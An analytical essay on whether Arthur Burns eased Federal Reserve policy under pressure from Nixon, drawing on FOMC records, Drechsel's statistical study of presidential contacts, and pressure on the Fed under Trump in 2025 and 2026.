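The accusation reached a wide public in July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. In *The Agony of the Federal Reserve*, a Fortune article, Sanford Rose wrote that the FOMC had balked at easier money in 1972 and that Burns had walked out of the meeting. According to Rose, Burns came back about an hour later, said he had just talked to the White House, and got his way. Burns denied it, and colleagues on the committee supported him.

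Readers could not check the story at the time, because the Fed kept the detailed records of FOMC meetings closed for about five years. The evidence released since gives it little support. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation*, the 2008 draft of Weise's study, includes long extracts from the 1971 and 1972 meetings, and nothing like the story appears in them. Abrams found no private recorded conversation between Nixon and Burns from 10 December 1971 to 14 February 1972, the weeks when the Fed eased most. Burns could have called an aide instead, so the tapes don't rule the story out.

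Even if the story were true, it would not settle Burns's motives. If he returned to the meeting with the president's backing, he may have been carrying out an order, or he may have been using the president's name to win a vote on a policy he already wanted. The FOMC records show a milder form of the same behaviour, in which Burns told his colleagues what the administration was thinking without leaving the meeting.

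### What Burns told the committee

Weise read the speeches of the Fed chairmen and the records of FOMC meetings from 1969 to 1981, which are detailed summaries through 1975 and transcripts from 1976. Other economists had searched the same papers for mistaken ideas about inflation. Weise instead looked for the reasons members gave at turning points, when the Fed gave up on restraint (1970, 1973 and 1974) or kept policy expansionary as inflation built up (1972 and 1977). He found at least as much evidence of political fears as of mistaken economics. In the 2012 article he added a statistical test and found that references to politics at the meetings were correlated with how loose or tight policy was. The correlation can't show whether political worries drove the decisions or whether members mentioned politics to defend decisions they wanted anyway.

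The pattern began at Burns's first meeting as chairman, on 10 February 1970. The staff offered two options: keep the federal funds rate just over 9 percent, or let it fall to between 7.5 and 8.5 percent. Only one member spoke for the lower rate, but Burns described the consensus as close to it. Two members protested that he had misdescribed the majority, and his version passed on a split vote.

At later meetings he gave his reasons. In March 1970 he warned that if the economy weakened and money stayed tight, the government would spend so much that inflation would return. He said he based this on "intimate knowledge of the thinking of members of the Administration." In April he brought up a housing bill before Congress. An amendment by Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat, would have made the Fed lend cheaply to home buyers. Burns said that unless Congress dropped or changed it, the Fed would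 end up like some Latin American central banks. In January 1971 he told members that the administration was losing confidence in them because money had grown too slowly, and that this was already affecting its budget plans.

These arguments describe a bargain rather than a surrender. Burns told the committee to ease a little so that the president and Congress would not do something worse. If he was right about the threat, a chairman who cared only about inflation might have made the same choice.

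The records from the winter of 1971–72 are harder to explain by economics alone. At the December meeting, which ended in the unanimous but uneasy vote to ease, Burns pointed out that M1 was set to grow at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent over the last four months of the year. He said some people were asking whether the Fed was trying to "nullify" the administration's programme. Four weeks later he called the committee together a week ahead of schedule to discuss the money supply again. Weise found no change in the economy or the staff's forecasts to explain the hurry, but Burns was due to testify before Congress on 9 February.

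At the January meeting Burns pressed for faster money growth, though he told members he believed, and was ready to argue, that slow growth had done the economy no damage so far because the Fed had supplied plenty of liquidity earlier. If growth did not pick up, he said, he would begin to fear for the economy, and there might also be "some validity in a charge" that the Fed was not supporting the policies of the administration and Congress. This is the strongest passage in the records for the view that politics influenced him. Burns also told Nixon in the Oval Office on 14 February that the "dry spell" had done no harm.

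Weise's evidence doesn't settle whether Burns was doing a favour for a friend. The political pressure discussed in these meetings also came from a Democratic Congress that wanted jobs as much as Nixon did, and both parties had voted for the president's economic programme. Burns could have been yielding to elected politicians in general, which is a different failing. His remarks may also not show his own motives, because he was trying to win the committee's votes and the threat of trouble from the White House was an argument that worked.

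In August 1972, when Governor Brimmer spoke of constraints on interest rates, Burns replied that none were political. He then said that the Fed was part of the government, that the public strongly opposed higher rates, and that the Fed "should not be eager" to raise them. In September, when two Reserve Bank presidents wanted an increase, Burns argued against it by warning that the Committee on Interest and Dividends, which he himself headed, might issue guidelines for interest rates and bring about a confrontation between the Fed and the executive branch.

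### The votes against him

If Burns favoured looser policy than his colleagues, they should have tended to dissent in favour of tighter policy. A dissent is a recorded vote against the committee's decision. Using Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock's (2014) compilation of dissents from every FOMC meeting, Drechsel counts 22 between Burns's arrival in February 1970 and the election in November 1972, 20 of them in favour of tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation in August 1974 there were 17, of which 12 were in favour of easier policy.

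Drechsel suggests that Burns may have done Nixon a favour before the election. The count fits that explanation, but also the others. A chairman who sincerely thought tight money was useless would also have faced opponents who wanted tighter money. The first period includes all of 1970, when the country was in recession for most of the year and Nixon's harshest pressure had not begun. The count also leaves out the doubts in December 1971, because the members with the clearest misgivings voted for the policy.

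The change after the election is more informative. Most of Burns's opponents on the committee now thought him too hard on inflation, whereas before the election they had thought him too soft. Part of the change must be due to inflation, which was rising fast in 1973, and part to new members. John Sheehan, whom Nixon appointed in 1972, said in July 1973 that he did not want to risk a relatively deep recession. Still, Burns would have been unlikely to end up on the tight side of the committee if he had no faith in monetary restraint.

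### The unexplained easing of late 1971

The other statistical evidence comes from a second work that the Romers published in 2004, *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*. They wanted to separate the Fed's ordinary responses to the economy from its other decisions. They first worked out, from the Fed's internal records, what federal funds rate the FOMC intended after each meeting from 1969 to 1996. Then they collected the forecasts that the staff had given members before each meeting and estimated how the committee usually reacted to them. In simplified form, the equation is:

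change in intended rate = *a* + *b* × (rate before the meeting) + *c* × (forecasts) + *d* × (revisions to forecasts) + *e*

The forecasts cover output growth and inflation from the previous quarter to two quarters ahead, and current unemployment. The revisions are the changes in the growth and inflation forecasts since the last meeting. The letters *a* to *d* are numbers estimated from all the meetings together. The last term, *e*, is the part of the rate change that the other terms don't explain, which economists call a monetary policy shock. For example, if the committee usually raised the rate by a quarter of a point when it had similar forecasts, but cut it by half a point this time, the shock is minus three quarters of a point.

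Drechsel reports that the shocks in the last quarter of 1971 add up to an easing of more than 1.5 percentage points. Abrams's figures show the market rate falling by a little less, from 5.32 percent in early October to 4.05 percent on 1 January. The two measures aren't identical, but together they suggest that the Fed would normally have responded to its staff's forecasts by leaving the rate about where it was or raising it slightly.

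Drechsel concludes that economic conditions did not warrant the easing and attributes it to Nixon's influence. The equation can't show that, because *e* contains everything the Romers left out, including growth in the money supply. Burns spent that winter telling his colleagues that M1 had almost stopped growing. The Romers also used one set of coefficients for all 27 years, so the equation compares Burns with an average that includes Volcker and Alan Greenspan, who were much less tolerant of inflation. A chairman who believed that price controls would hold inflation down, and that he could safely ease while they lasted, would produce a large unexplained easing even without pressure from the president.

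Drechsel notes that the Romers regard politics as one of the basic sources of such shocks, and he estimates that political pressure accounts for 8 percent of their series. That figure covers the whole period and reveals little about any one quarter, but it is a reason not to treat every unexplained move as political. The series does rule out the simplest defence of Burns, that he cut rates as an ordinary response to worsening forecasts.

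### What he believed about inflation

Abrams argues that Burns knew better, and cites Burns's book *Prosperity without Inflation* (1957) as evidence. Burns wrote that the country was in no danger of runaway inflation unless its monetary and fiscal policies became "utterly reckless." But he warned that gradual inflation could gather momentum and end in depression, and he said that inflation was "not an act of God." He also noted with approval that the money supply had been under tight control since 1951 and had grown by "a mere 4 percent" over 1955 and 1956. In 1971, when Burns was chairman of the Federal Reserve, M1 grew by 6.8 percent in a single year.

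Burns's testimony to Congress in the summer of 1971 appears to break with his earlier views. He said that a year or two before, people had generally expected so much idle capacity to slow inflation, but "this has not happened, either here or abroad." DeLong bases his case on this passage. He writes that monetary policy did not contain inflation in the early 1970s because nobody tried it, and that nobody tried it because the Fed chairman "did not believe it would work."

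The two statements conflict less than Abrams suggests. The book is about how inflation gets out of control, and the testimony is about whether a recession can bring it down. Burns could have believed in 1971 that reckless monetary expansion causes inflation and that moderate unemployment no longer cures it. Abrams concedes that, with controls in place from August, Burns may have thought easier money would create jobs with little added inflation.

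Hetzel gives the fullest account of this side of Burns. He describes Burns as a fierce opponent of inflation who nevertheless presided over price rises of 6.5 percent a year because he attributed them to special factors that the Fed could do little about. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Inflation Whipped Us*, which summarises Hetzel's article, reports that Burns doubted the Fed could do much against inflation by regulating the money supply. Drechsel objects that Hetzel does not discuss the unexplained easing and wrote before the diary came out. The first objection is unfair, since Hetzel published six years before the Romers did. The second is reasonable, but much in the diary supports Hetzel, above all Burns's long argument to Nixon in November 1970 that wage costs were pushing up prices regardless of demand.

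Some of Hetzel's readers have gone further than he did. Uneasy Money describes a "startling rehabilitation" of Burns by Karl Smith in 2013, based on Hetzel's research. Hughes, in *Rethinking Arthur Burns, the “Worst” Fed Chair in History*, suggests that Burns might offer a strategy for fighting inflation today.

Unlike Hetzel, Weise thinks Burns understood that money caused inflation. He quotes testimony from July 1974 in which Burns said that monetary policy could in theory have offset the other forces pushing up prices. Burns said he had "no quarrel" with people who saw fast money growth as a permissive cause of inflation, but that stopping it would have caused "serious financial disorder and economic dislocation." To explain such remarks, economists who blame the inflation on mistaken ideas have to suppose that Burns and his colleagues changed their theory of inflation in the mid-1970s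 and then changed it back, which Weise finds implausible.

He also found a direct test in the records. In March 1973 the staff showed the FOMC what its economic model predicted for the end of 1974 under three rates of M1 growth. Inflation that spring was 4.0 percent and unemployment was 4.9 percent.

| M1 growth per year | Inflation at the end of 1974 | Unemployment at the end of 1974 |
|---|---|---|
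| 7 percent | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 5.5 percent | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 percent | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The committee chose a range of 5 to 5.5 percent, which would keep inflation from rising but not reduce it. The members had a forecast that tighter money would reduce inflation but raise unemployment, and they rejected that option. The staff did not exaggerate the effect on unemployment. Weise calculated that the model implied 6.4 points of extra unemployment for a quarter of a year for each point taken off inflation. When the Fed tightened in 1974, the actual figure was 8.3.

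This is good evidence about 1973 but weaker evidence about December 1971, when Burns had just seen a recession fail to stop inflation. It does show that Weise and Hetzel disagree less than they seem to. In an interview with the Richmond Fed (2023), Hetzel said that if costs drive inflation, restoring stable prices requires high unemployment, which people at the Fed thought would be "socially unacceptable." Weise says that the Fed knew how to stop inflation but thought the public would not tolerate the remedy. Both describe a chairman who decided against stopping inflation because of the number of jobs it would destroy. *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (2003), which is based on the FOMC's records from Burns's years, also finds that the Fed perceived political pressure as well as a trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

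### The tapes and the diary

The tapes changed what people knew about Nixon more than what they knew about Burns. They show that Nixon pressured Burns, but they don't record Burns saying that he thought the policy was wrong. Abrams, who has studied the recordings closely, concludes that whether Burns responded to pressure or to his own convictions "may never be definitively determined."

Burns's diary, which Abrams did not have, has not settled whether he yielded to Nixon or agreed with him. Drechsel searched the diary for signs that pressure had changed policy and found no "smoking gun." In November 1971 Burns wrote that he had told Nixon the Fed would not let the money supply decline, and that when Nixon raised the subject again, Burns "reminded him that I was looking after that properly." In February 1972 he told Nixon not to worry about the Fed starving the economy.

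In these entries Burns sounds like a man calming a nervous client. He doesn't describe being forced into anything, and his wording implies that faster money growth was already his own policy. But he left his promises of March 1971 out of the diary, so the lack of any admission there is weak evidence that he didn't yield. People who give in to a friend also often don't describe it that way, even to themselves.

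### Loyalty and selection

That makes the loyalty explanation attractive but also hard to test. Burns told Nixon that the good of the economy and Nixon's political interests had never conflicted. Both a sincere believer and someone whose loyalty had distorted his judgement would have said this.

One way around the problem is to compare chairmen. Weise reads the 1969 records as showing that Martin, in his last year, was willing to keep money tight even at the risk of a recession. That August, Martin told the committee not to prove the sceptics right by easing as soon as it heard the word "recession." The funds rate was still above 9 percent when he left, and Burns began to bring it down at his first meeting. Weise thinks that if Nixon had not replaced Martin, the Fed might have beaten inflation then. On this evidence, Nixon got much of the change he wanted by choosing the chairman, before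 he had applied any pressure. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the recession was only a month or so old when Martin left, and no one knows how long he would have kept money tight.

Other researchers have looked for a political business cycle in Fed policy across many elections, and most have found none. Abrams and Plamen Iossifov found one only where the president and the chairman belonged to the same party, as Nixon and Burns did. That fits loyalty better than pressure, since presidents put pressure on chairmen of either party. Pagliuca extends the idea to the rest of the FOMC, arguing that its members' political alignment is itself a channel through which politics may influence monetary policy. But there have been few presidential elections since 1951, and fewer with a chairman of the president's party, so Burns alone could account for much of such a pattern.

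Burns was also not a simple loyalist, since he had disagreed with Nixon over incomes policy and at Camp David. Loyalty could have shaped his judgement only where he was already half persuaded, as he was about monetary policy in late 1971, when unemployment was 6 percent and prices were under legal control.

### Facts that separate the explanations

Most of the familiar evidence is consistent with Burns having been weak, mistaken or loyal. The Fed eased before an election, hawkish members objected, unemployment was high, and Burns told Nixon what he was doing.

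The later tightening is better evidence of whether Burns yielded or agreed. In January 1973 the Fed began raising its target for the funds rate, which went from 5–6 percent to 10–11 percent by August. Weise thinks this was possible because unemployment had fallen to 5 percent, the Committee on Interest and Dividends had become less of an obstacle, and the election was over. In 1974 Burns tightened again. He told the FOMC in March that the Fed could and should resist political pressure for inflationary policies, though he added that neither the administration nor Congress was applying any at the time. Lubik, Matthes and Sablik (2016), in *The Burns Disinflation of 1974*, argue that the disinflation usually credited to Volcker had its roots in that year. This record fits a chairman who thought monetary restraint worked and used it when he had political cover, not one who thought it was useless.

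The views of other committee members count against the idea that Burns was simply doing Nixon a favour. At the April 1972 meeting, Governor Sherman Maisel, a Johnson appointee, defended fast growth by saying that the administration wanted at least that much. If the economy grew too fast in 1973, he said, the Fed would not have caused the problem. Burns endorsed his comments. Brimmer, also appointed by Johnson, argued that the government had decided to fight inflation with controls and that anyone who wanted to do more should ask for tighter controls. Maisel had said as early as 1969, when Martin was still chairman, that the Fed should give heavy weight to the president's stated goals. Neither man owed Nixon anything, but both thought that elected officials set the goals and that the Fed should help reach them. A committee with that outlook needed little pressure from the president.

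The Fed's second easing, under Ford and Carter, supports the same conclusion, since the political climate Weise describes and the theory Hetzel describes both outlasted Nixon's presidency.

The remaining case for Nixon's influence rests on the winter of 1971–72. On the evidence, Burns had no settled conviction against easier money when unemployment was 6 percent. But he cut the discount rate partly to push his committee into easing, called it together early over figures that he believed had not yet done harm, and answered to the president for the result. A chairman with no tie to the White House would probably have eased somewhat too. Abrams asks whether that chairman would have been as eager as Burns or would have sided with Hayes. Most likely, he would have taken a position between the two, making smaller cuts and giving the committee a chance to discuss them first.

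## Measuring what presidential pressure does to prices

A chairman with no tie to Nixon would probably have eased monetary policy less than Burns, so Nixon's pressure probably added something to the inflation that followed. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, has made the most detailed attempt to measure how much. In the April 2026 version of his study, he estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises American prices by about 7 percent over the following decade.

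### Counting the contacts

The White House keeps a log of the president's day, often to the minute, and the presidential libraries later open it to researchers. Drechsel and his assistants searched the logs from 1933, Franklin Roosevelt's first year, to 2016, Barack Obama's last full year, for contacts with Fed officials. George H. W. Bush's logs existed only on paper, so one assistant spent a week in Texas photographing them, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Study*. A typical entry, for 19 July 1980, shows that Jimmy Carter met Paul Volcker at 10:15 for twenty minutes.

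The study found more than 800 contacts between presidents and Fed officials, including meetings, telephone calls, meals and ceremonies. The average contact lasted 53 minutes, and 92 percent were with the Fed chairman. Nixon had 160 in five and a half years, while Bill Clinton had 6 in eight. Contacts were common in the 1960s and 1970s and rare in the 1990s, with no clear difference between the parties. The average quarter had three, but Nixon and Burns had 17 in each of the last two quarters of 1971, more than one a week.

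The number of contacts between a president and the Fed doesn't measure pressure. In *Thomas Drechsel on the Effects of Political Pressure*, a Macro Musings podcast interview, Drechsel said that a president and a chairman "could be talking about baseball." A president also has good reason to call the Fed when the economy is in trouble, so comparing the number of contacts with later inflation would mix the effects of pressure with the effects of the trouble that prompted the calls.

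### From contacts to pressure

To separate the two, Drechsel uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that each predict one series from the past values of all the series. His six quarterly series are the number of contacts, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the price level, output, government spending, and the deficit as a share of output. Each equation uses the previous eight quarters of data.

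The analysis uses the equations' forecast errors. Suppose that in one quarter there are eight more contacts than the equations predicted, the interest rate is half a point lower, and prices are slightly higher. The president may have pressured the Fed, or the Fed may have cut rates for its own reasons and the president called to ask about the rising prices. Economists call such underlying causes shocks. Each quarter's errors are a mixture of several shocks, and many different mixtures fit the data equally well.

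Drechsel rules out most of the mixtures by defining what a political pressure shock looks like. It must raise the number of contacts in the quarter it occurs, and it must lower the interest rate and raise prices in that quarter and the next. Economists call these sign restrictions, because they fix the direction of a change but not its size. He puts no restriction on output, so the data can show whether pressure helps the economy.

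He then assumes, from the historical record, that political pressure explains more of the jump in contacts in the last two quarters of 1971 than all other shocks combined. His evidence is the Nixon tapes, Burns's diary, the rate cuts that the Romers' equation could not explain, and the dissents on the FOMC.

A computer generates many ways of dividing the forecast errors among shocks and keeps those that obey the rules. A version fails if bad economic news explains most of the 34 contacts in late 1971, however well that version fits the other eighty years. In each version that passes, Drechsel traces what happens to prices and output after a pressure shock. The middle result is his estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is.

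### Where the 7 percent comes from

Drechsel reports that a shock adding ten contacts in one quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point. Prices rise slowly and end up about 4 percent higher after several years. Output, unemployment and the deficit show no clear change.

Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months. Half of that is 17, or 1.7 times the ten contacts in the shock, and 1.7 times 4 percent gives the figure for Nixon, 6.8 percent.

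The same calculation for all 34 contacts gives 13.6 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year over a decade. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, a rise of about 7 percent a year. By Drechsel's numbers, Nixon's pressure in late 1971 therefore explains less than a fifth of the inflation of the following decade, and he stresses that many other shocks also raised prices.

The multiplication is rough. Drechsel points out that it treats every contact as pressure, although an ordinary quarter had three. It may also count some pressure twice. In his model, contacts stay above normal for about two years after a shock, so some of the 17 contacts in the last quarter of 1971 may be the result of pressure in the previous quarter. Both problems make the 7 percent estimate too high.

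The estimates have also fallen since the 2023 version, though not by enough to change the conclusion. In a column for the Centre for Economic Policy Research about that version, Drechsel wrote that ten contacts raised prices by 5 percent after four years, and that half of Nixon's pressure raised them by more than 8 percent. Maryland Today reported 16 percent for all of Nixon's pressure.

The statistical uncertainty is larger. At several points in the years after the shock, the middle 68 percent of the results all show higher prices. Economists who use this method often report a 68 percent range, but researchers in many other fields would ask for 90 or 95 percent. The shock most likely raised prices, but the size of the increase could be quite different from 4 percent.

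Drechsel also finds that pressure shocks added to inflation under Johnson, Ford and Carter, but played almost no role under Clinton. The direct evidence for Ford and Carter is thinner than for Nixon. Ford told Congress in 1974 that he had "personally been assured by the Chairman" that money and credit would grow enough to meet the economy's needs. The Romers mention a claim that Burns kept policy loose early in Carter's term because he hoped to be reappointed as chairman. If this is right, Carter had influence over Burns that did not depend on friendship.

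### Higher prices without more jobs

An ordinary cut in interest rates usually creates some jobs. Drechsel estimated the effects of such a cut in the same model, using data up to 1987. Output was about 2 percent higher two years later, and prices were back where they started within a few quarters. After political pressure that lowered rates by the same amount, prices stayed higher and output did not clearly rise.

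He thinks people's expectations explain the difference. In the Livingston Survey, which has collected economists' forecasts since 1946, expected inflation was about 4 percentage points higher five to six years after a pressure shock than before it. After an ordinary easing of the same size, it rose by about one point.

Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, her comments on an earlier version of the study, explains how expectations could cancel the gain in jobs. In a simplified form of her model, the central bank chooses inflation to make this sum as small as possible:

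*y*² + (π – 2 – ω)²

Here *y* is how far output is above normal, π is inflation, 2 percent is the usual target, and ω is the extra inflation the president wants. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected, so *y* equals π minus expected inflation.

If the president wants two extra points of inflation and nobody knows, people expect 2 percent, the central bank chooses 3 percent, and output rises by one point. If everybody knows, the news of the pressure has, in Handlan's words, "ruined the surprise." People would still be wrong if they expected 3 percent, because the bank would then choose 3.5. Their expectations are right only at 4 percent, so the president gets twice as much extra inflation as before and no rise in output.

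Drechsel tested the idea by counting articles about presidential pressure on the Fed in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. When he added the condition that a pressure shock must increase this coverage, his estimate of how much the same cut in interest rates raised prices went from 4 percent to more than 8 percent.

The timing fits Handlan's explanation less well. In the survey, expectations begin to rise only about three years after the shock, and press coverage also increased years after the contacts did. If people did not adjust their expectations until then, the first two years should look like an ordinary easing, with more jobs. Drechsel does not find such a gain, but his output estimates are too imprecise to rule out one of 2 percent.

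### The other shocks of the 1970s

Nixon ended the gold link and imposed price controls in the same quarter that his contacts with Burns jumped. Drechsel therefore ran the model without the contacts and looked for the shock that contributed most to inflation in late 1971. After that shock, prices rose only briefly and output rose strongly. He also counted only the meetings where Nixon and Burns were alone, because foreign policy advisers such as Henry Kissinger usually attended talks about the dollar. In that version, prices rose faster, but the estimate was less certain.

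| What Drechsel isolates | Prices | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure, main estimate | About 4% higher after several years | No clear change |
| Same sign restrictions, no assumption about 1971 | Near zero after three quarters | Too uncertain to tell |
| Pressure that also increases press coverage | More than 8% higher | No clear change |
| Any unexpected rise in contacts | 4–5% higher after several years | No clear change |
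| Main inflationary shock of late 1971, without contacts | Short-lived rise | Strong rise |
| Ordinary easing, 1933–1987 | Back to the start within a few quarters | About 2% higher after two years |

When Drechsel drops the assumption about 1971, the lasting rise in prices disappears, so his main result depends heavily on one episode, just before a decade of high inflation. The fourth row of the table is somewhat reassuring because it treats no president differently and still shows higher prices.

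Drechsel also added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on Martin and again found a strong and lasting rise in prices. Johnson's case suits the method less well than Nixon's, because Drechsel defines pressure as something that lowers interest rates but uses the last quarter of 1965, when the Fed raised the discount rate against Johnson's wishes. The bargain of early 1967, when the Fed eased, is a better match.

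Handlan's main doubt is whether the model can separate the effect of Nixon's pressure from that of the jump in oil prices two years later, when the effect of a pressure shock on prices is still building. Its estimate of Nixon's effect could therefore include inflation that the oil producers caused. Drechsel added oil prices to his series and found the same result. Handlan had already warned that this might not be enough, and suggested requiring an oil shock to explain the inflation of 1973. She also proposed treating early 1972 as a change in the Fed's preferences, since the Romers had found that the FOMC then thought unemployment was high enough to justify the risk of inflation. Some of the inflation now attributed to Nixon's pressure might then be attributed to the committee's own beliefs instead.

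The effect on prices weakens when Drechsel leaves out the years before 1951, so part of the effect he measures comes from a time when the Fed was mostly letting the Treasury decide interest rates.

### Did Nixon get his boom?

Abrams and Butkiewicz think Nixon's pressure on the Fed gave him an economic boom for the 1972 election, and output did grow fast that year. Drechsel, however, finds that presidential pressure doesn't raise output.

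Both could be right, since the economy might have boomed in 1972 for other reasons. Nixon had also used the federal budget to stimulate it, the dollar was cheaper, and controls were holding prices down. Drechsel's test of late 1971 without the contacts also suggests this, because output rose strongly after that shock. If so, Nixon would largely have had the boom anyway, and the pressure on Burns mostly added inflation.

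But the evidence for this is weak. The estimates for output are very uncertain, and they describe an average effect over eight decades rather than what happened in 1972. Drechsel also suggests that low interest rates may please voters without raising total output, for example by making mortgages easier to get. Nixon's approval rating rose through 1972 to 62 percent around the election. Most of the inflation came afterwards, so he may have gained politically even if the economy gained nothing.

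### What the study takes for granted

Drechsel's results can't show that Burns yielded, because Drechsel assumes that he did. He defines a pressure shock as one that lowers interest rates, and requires such shocks to explain most of the contacts in late 1971. If Burns eased because he believed in easier money, the model would still attribute his decision to pressure. Drechsel said in the podcast interview that his strategy assumes Burns gave in. He called the evidence circumstantial and accepted that the question is "not crystal clear."

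The assumption is easier to defend for the last quarter of 1971 than for the third. In July the Fed was still raising the discount rate, and over the summer Nixon and Burns argued mainly about wages, prices and gold. Drechsel also counts social occasions, including church visits, and that September Burns was invited to a concert and to church services. He reports that moving the dates of his assumption changes the results little.

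The count also leaves out some of the most effective pressure, such as George Shultz's regular talks with Burns that winter, because Drechsel counts only contacts with the president himself. He claims only that he can measure these contacts in the same way for every president, not that they are the only channel of pressure.

### Chairmen from the president's party

Abrams and Iossifov (2006), in *Does the Fed Contribute to a Political Business Cycle?*, found that monetary policy became significantly looser in the seven quarters before a presidential election, but only when the Fed chairman belonged to the president's party. For the 1972 election, that period began in early 1971. They did not measure pressure. They used a Taylor rule, a formula that gives the interest rate a central bank would normally set for a given level of inflation and output. Policy is unusually loose when the actual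 rate is below the formula's.

The pattern does not hold in the later years, though. Tempelman (2007), in *A commentary on "Does the Fed contribute to a political business cycle?"*, objected that the 1957–2004 sample hid a change in how the Fed worked. He found insufficient evidence of a cycle after 1979, under Volcker and Alan Greenspan. Kuper (2017), in *The powers that are*, also found no election cycle under Greenspan, and no sign that party politics explained the Fed's departures from the Taylor rule. Greenspan was a Republican who served under three Republican presidents, so sharing a party with the president can't be enough on its own to produce the effect.

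### What traders made of Trump's tweets

Donald Trump pressured the Fed in public. Drechsel's method would hardly detect this pressure, since the Fed chairmen's calendars show only 9 contacts with Trump in his first term. Handlan suggests that public and private pressure may substitute for each other.

*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019), a working paper later extended to January 2021, measured how traders reacted to Trump's tweets calling for lower rates. It used contracts that pay out according to the average federal funds rate in a particular month, so their prices reflect the rate traders expect. The paper compared prices a few seconds before each tweet with prices five minutes after it. Other news is unlikely to have moved the market in such a short window, and the paper left out tweets that coincided with related news.

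The average tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed usually moves its rate by 25 basis points, so each tweet raised the probability of a cut by about 1 percentage point. Contracts that expired before the next FOMC meeting did not move, as one would expect if traders were reacting to what the Fed might do. Over a full day, the average fall was 2.15 basis points. Adding up all the tweets gives a fall of 64 basis points in the rate expected over the next few meetings. By comparison, the Fed had raised rates by 225 basis points between 2015 and 2018.

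This shows that traders thought Trump might influence the Fed, but not that he did. But Bianchi and colleagues estimate that the policy rate itself fell after the tweets. Because stock prices rose, they reject the explanation that the tweets revealed bad economic news. However, rate cuts tend to raise stock prices, and the Fed had economic reasons for its cuts in 2019, when growth seemed to be slowing. Drechsel said his impression, which he had not studied systematically, was that the chairman, Jerome Powell, did not give in.

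Traders' expectations can put pressure on the Fed. The Fed watches what traders expect, and a chairman who doesn't want to surprise them may cut rates partly because they think he will. A president who shifts those expectations can then influence policy without persuading anyone on the committee or making the kind of private calls Nixon relied on.

*Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) extended the question to public pressure by presidents, members of Congress and other officials from 1988 to 2025. Three language models sorted Reuters reports, and the economists kept only the events on which at least two models agreed. Each call for lower rates reduced the rate expected in the next three months by about one basis point. The effect was larger when the Board of Governors was politically aligned with the administration, which gives some support to Abrams and Iossifov. The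 estimated effect was also larger for the other presidents than for Trump.

Baretti and colleagues found no effect on the inflation that markets expected, whereas Drechsel found a large effect on the inflation that economists forecast. The results may differ because Baretti and colleagues measured daily movements, while the forecasts in Drechsel's data took about three years to change. Or investors after 1988 may have trusted the Fed to resist pressure. Drechsel's sample includes the 1970s, when the Fed eased under pressure and inflation followed.

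## 2025 and 2026: public attacks and private calls under Trump

After the inflation of the 1970s, presidents and Fed chairmen kept a greater distance from each other. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump Has Called Warsh Repeatedly Since He Became Fed Chair*, a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026, the two sides met routinely in the 1960s. By the 1980s they communicated mostly through the Treasury secretary, and in later decades the White House usually arranged meetings with the chairman in advance to avoid suspicion that the president was steering a rate decision. Drechsel's count of six contacts between Bill Clinton and the Fed in eight years is consistent with this account.

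No law required presidents to keep their distance from the Fed. In 1992 George H. W. Bush publicly complained that the Fed was cutting rates too slowly, and he later blamed his election defeat that year on Alan Greenspan, whom he had reappointed as chairman. Presidents from Bill Clinton to Barack Obama avoided pressuring the Fed in public. Donald Trump dropped this restraint in his first term and went much further after he returned to office in January 2025.

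### Trump and Jerome Powell

Trump chose Jerome Powell as chairman in 2017 after also interviewing Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Good relations between Trump and Powell lasted about five months, according to Mint's *How Warsh raised rates without drawing Trump's ire*, another Wall Street Journal report. Trump's attacks began in earnest in the autumn of 2018, as the Fed kept raising rates and the stock market wobbled. Powell took the president's few calls and went to the White House the three times Trump invited him, but made clear that he did not think his job included advising the president on the economy. Trump took this as stonewalling and compared their conversations to "talking to a wall."

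In his second term Trump nicknamed Powell "too late" and repeatedly threatened to fire him. The Fed cut its rate six times between September 2024 and December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026), but Trump wanted a rate of 1 percent or lower. The first cuts came before he returned to office, so the Fed had its own reasons to ease. It is hard to tell whether his demands contributed to the later ones.

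In December 2025, while he was considering Powell's successor, Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted the next chairman to consult him about rates. "I'm a smart voice and should be listened to," he said. Nixon had wanted much the same from Burns, but he asked for it privately while praising the Fed's independence in public.

### The criminal investigation

In January 2026 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell and served the Fed with subpoenas. The investigation concerned brief testimony Powell had given about a large building renovation (Rugaber 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department ended the investigation in late April.

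The Senate probably mattered as much as the judge. Trump had nominated Warsh as the next chairman, and Mint reports that the administration dropped the case only after the case threatened to hold up his confirmation. Senators had this leverage only because Powell's term as chairman was about to end, which gave them a nominee to delay.

The for-cause rule did not apply, because it limits the president's power to remove a governor but does not prevent prosecutors from charging one. The newspaper stories of July 1971 could embarrass Burns, but Powell faced possible criminal charges while still leading decisions on interest rates.

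Trump had also threatened to fire Powell if he did not leave the Board when his term as chairman ended in mid-May. Powell stayed on as a governor, as Marriner Eccles had done after Truman took the chairmanship from him. According to WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*, Powell's term as governor runs until January 2028, and by staying he prevented Trump from filling the seat.

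### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, whom President Joe Biden had appointed in 2022. No president had ever tried to remove a Fed governor. Cook's term runs until 2038, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026).

Trump accused Cook of mortgage fraud. According to the news agency AP, the allegation is that she claimed two properties, one in Michigan and one in Georgia, as her primary residence in June and July 2021, before she joined the Board. Borrowers can get a lower interest rate and a smaller down payment on a primary residence than on a second home or a rental property. Cook denied any wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. She sued to keep her job, and lower courts let her stay while the case continued.

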